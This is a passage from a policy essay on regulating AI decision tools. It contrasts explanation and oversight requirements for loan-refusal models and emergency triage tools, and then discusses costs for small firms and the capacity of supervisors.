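Suppose an emergency department wants a tool that rates arriving patients from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait), using their age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. The proposals from finance don't cover hospitals, but a regulator faces the same four choices and could reasonably make them differently.

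| Choice | Loan refusal | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do what | The applicant checks her data, contests the refusal or improves her position | The nurse decides within a minute or two whether to overrule the rating |
| Complex model | Only if it clearly beats a good interpretable model | Only if it misses fewer urgent patients than nurses and a simple points card do |
| Main check | Rerun the model with the changes in the letter and look for omitted reasons | Trial at the hospital, with results for each patient group |
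| If it falls short | Decide again with a scorecard or a person who has the full facts | Nurses triage without the tool |

A loan applicant has weeks to read a letter and can reapply if the bank corrects its mistake. A patient whom a triage tool wrongly sends to the waiting room may die there, and no explanation afterwards can reverse that. The regulator should therefore put more weight on preventing errors in triage and on letting applicants contest them in lending.

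The hospital also learns more from testing than the bank does. Within days, it knows which patients needed intensive care, including those the tool rated as able to wait, while the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The hospital can first have the tool rate every patient without showing nurses the ratings. It can compare the tool with the National Early Warning Score, a simple points card for vital signs that British hospitals already use.

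A silent trial can still mislead in the way the pneumonia data did, because nurses already treat some high-risk patients quickly. Doctors should therefore write test cases for patients they know to be at risk and check how the tool rates them before it goes live. Buscemi and colleagues list other safeguards that fit this use, including stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and a way to hand control back to people if the system fails.

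The nurse still needs some explanation, but a SHAP card would take her too long to read. The screen could show the two or three measurements that most affected the rating and flag any that are missing. She could then notice at a glance if a colleague had typed an oxygen level of 96% instead of 86%. The regulator could let her move a patient up without giving a reason but require a doctor's agreement to move one down, because wrongly moving a patient down can do far more harm than wrongly moving one up.

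The patient also has a claim to reasons, though it comes later. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage in Annex III, so Article 86 can apply to it, which is not true of most diagnostic devices. A patient who suffered harm after a long wait would want to know what the tool recommended and whether the nurse followed it. The hospital can answer only if it logged the measurements, the rating, the software version and the nurse's decision.

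### Small firms and supervisors

Exceptions for complex models favour large firms, which have more data to prove a gain and more staff to run the safeguards. The standards are cheap by comparison. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20, although the logging draft refers companies to three further standards. Choosing a suitable explanation method is harder than buying the standards, and Sovrano and colleagues note that smaller companies in particular struggle with it.

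A regulator can lower these costs by making an interpretable model the easy option. A small lender using a scorecard with, say, at most ten factors could skip the comparison with challenger models and the stability tests for explanations. It would still have to check the scorecard's accuracy, compare results across groups and send proper letters. A vendor that sells a complex model to 200 small lenders could run the comparisons and build the explanation card templates once, but each lender would still need to check the model on its own borrowers.

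Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. Regulators differ widely on how to treat such models. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude almost any language model a bank rents.

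Supervisors need people who can recognise a weak challenger, read an explanation card and test whether it is true. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect training them to be difficult, since even interpretable models can be hard to understand. Buscemi and colleagues describe EU member states as unevenly prepared. A national authority with few specialists could start by picking 50 refused applications at random, making the changes suggested in each letter and running the bank's model on the changed applications. If the model still refused many of them, the authority would know that many of those letters were wrong, without having to understand the whole model.
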